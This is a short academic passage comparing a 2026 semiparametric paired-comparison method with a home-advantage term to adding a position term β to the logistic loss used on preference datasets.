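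Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, combine an unknown symmetric link with an explicit home-advantage term. Besides the venue, their method requires a continuous measurement that varies between comparisons, affects who wins, and has a range wide enough to outweigh both the quality gap and the noise. Few preference datasets are likely to contain such a measurement, while adding β to the logistic loss requires only the slot each response appeared in.
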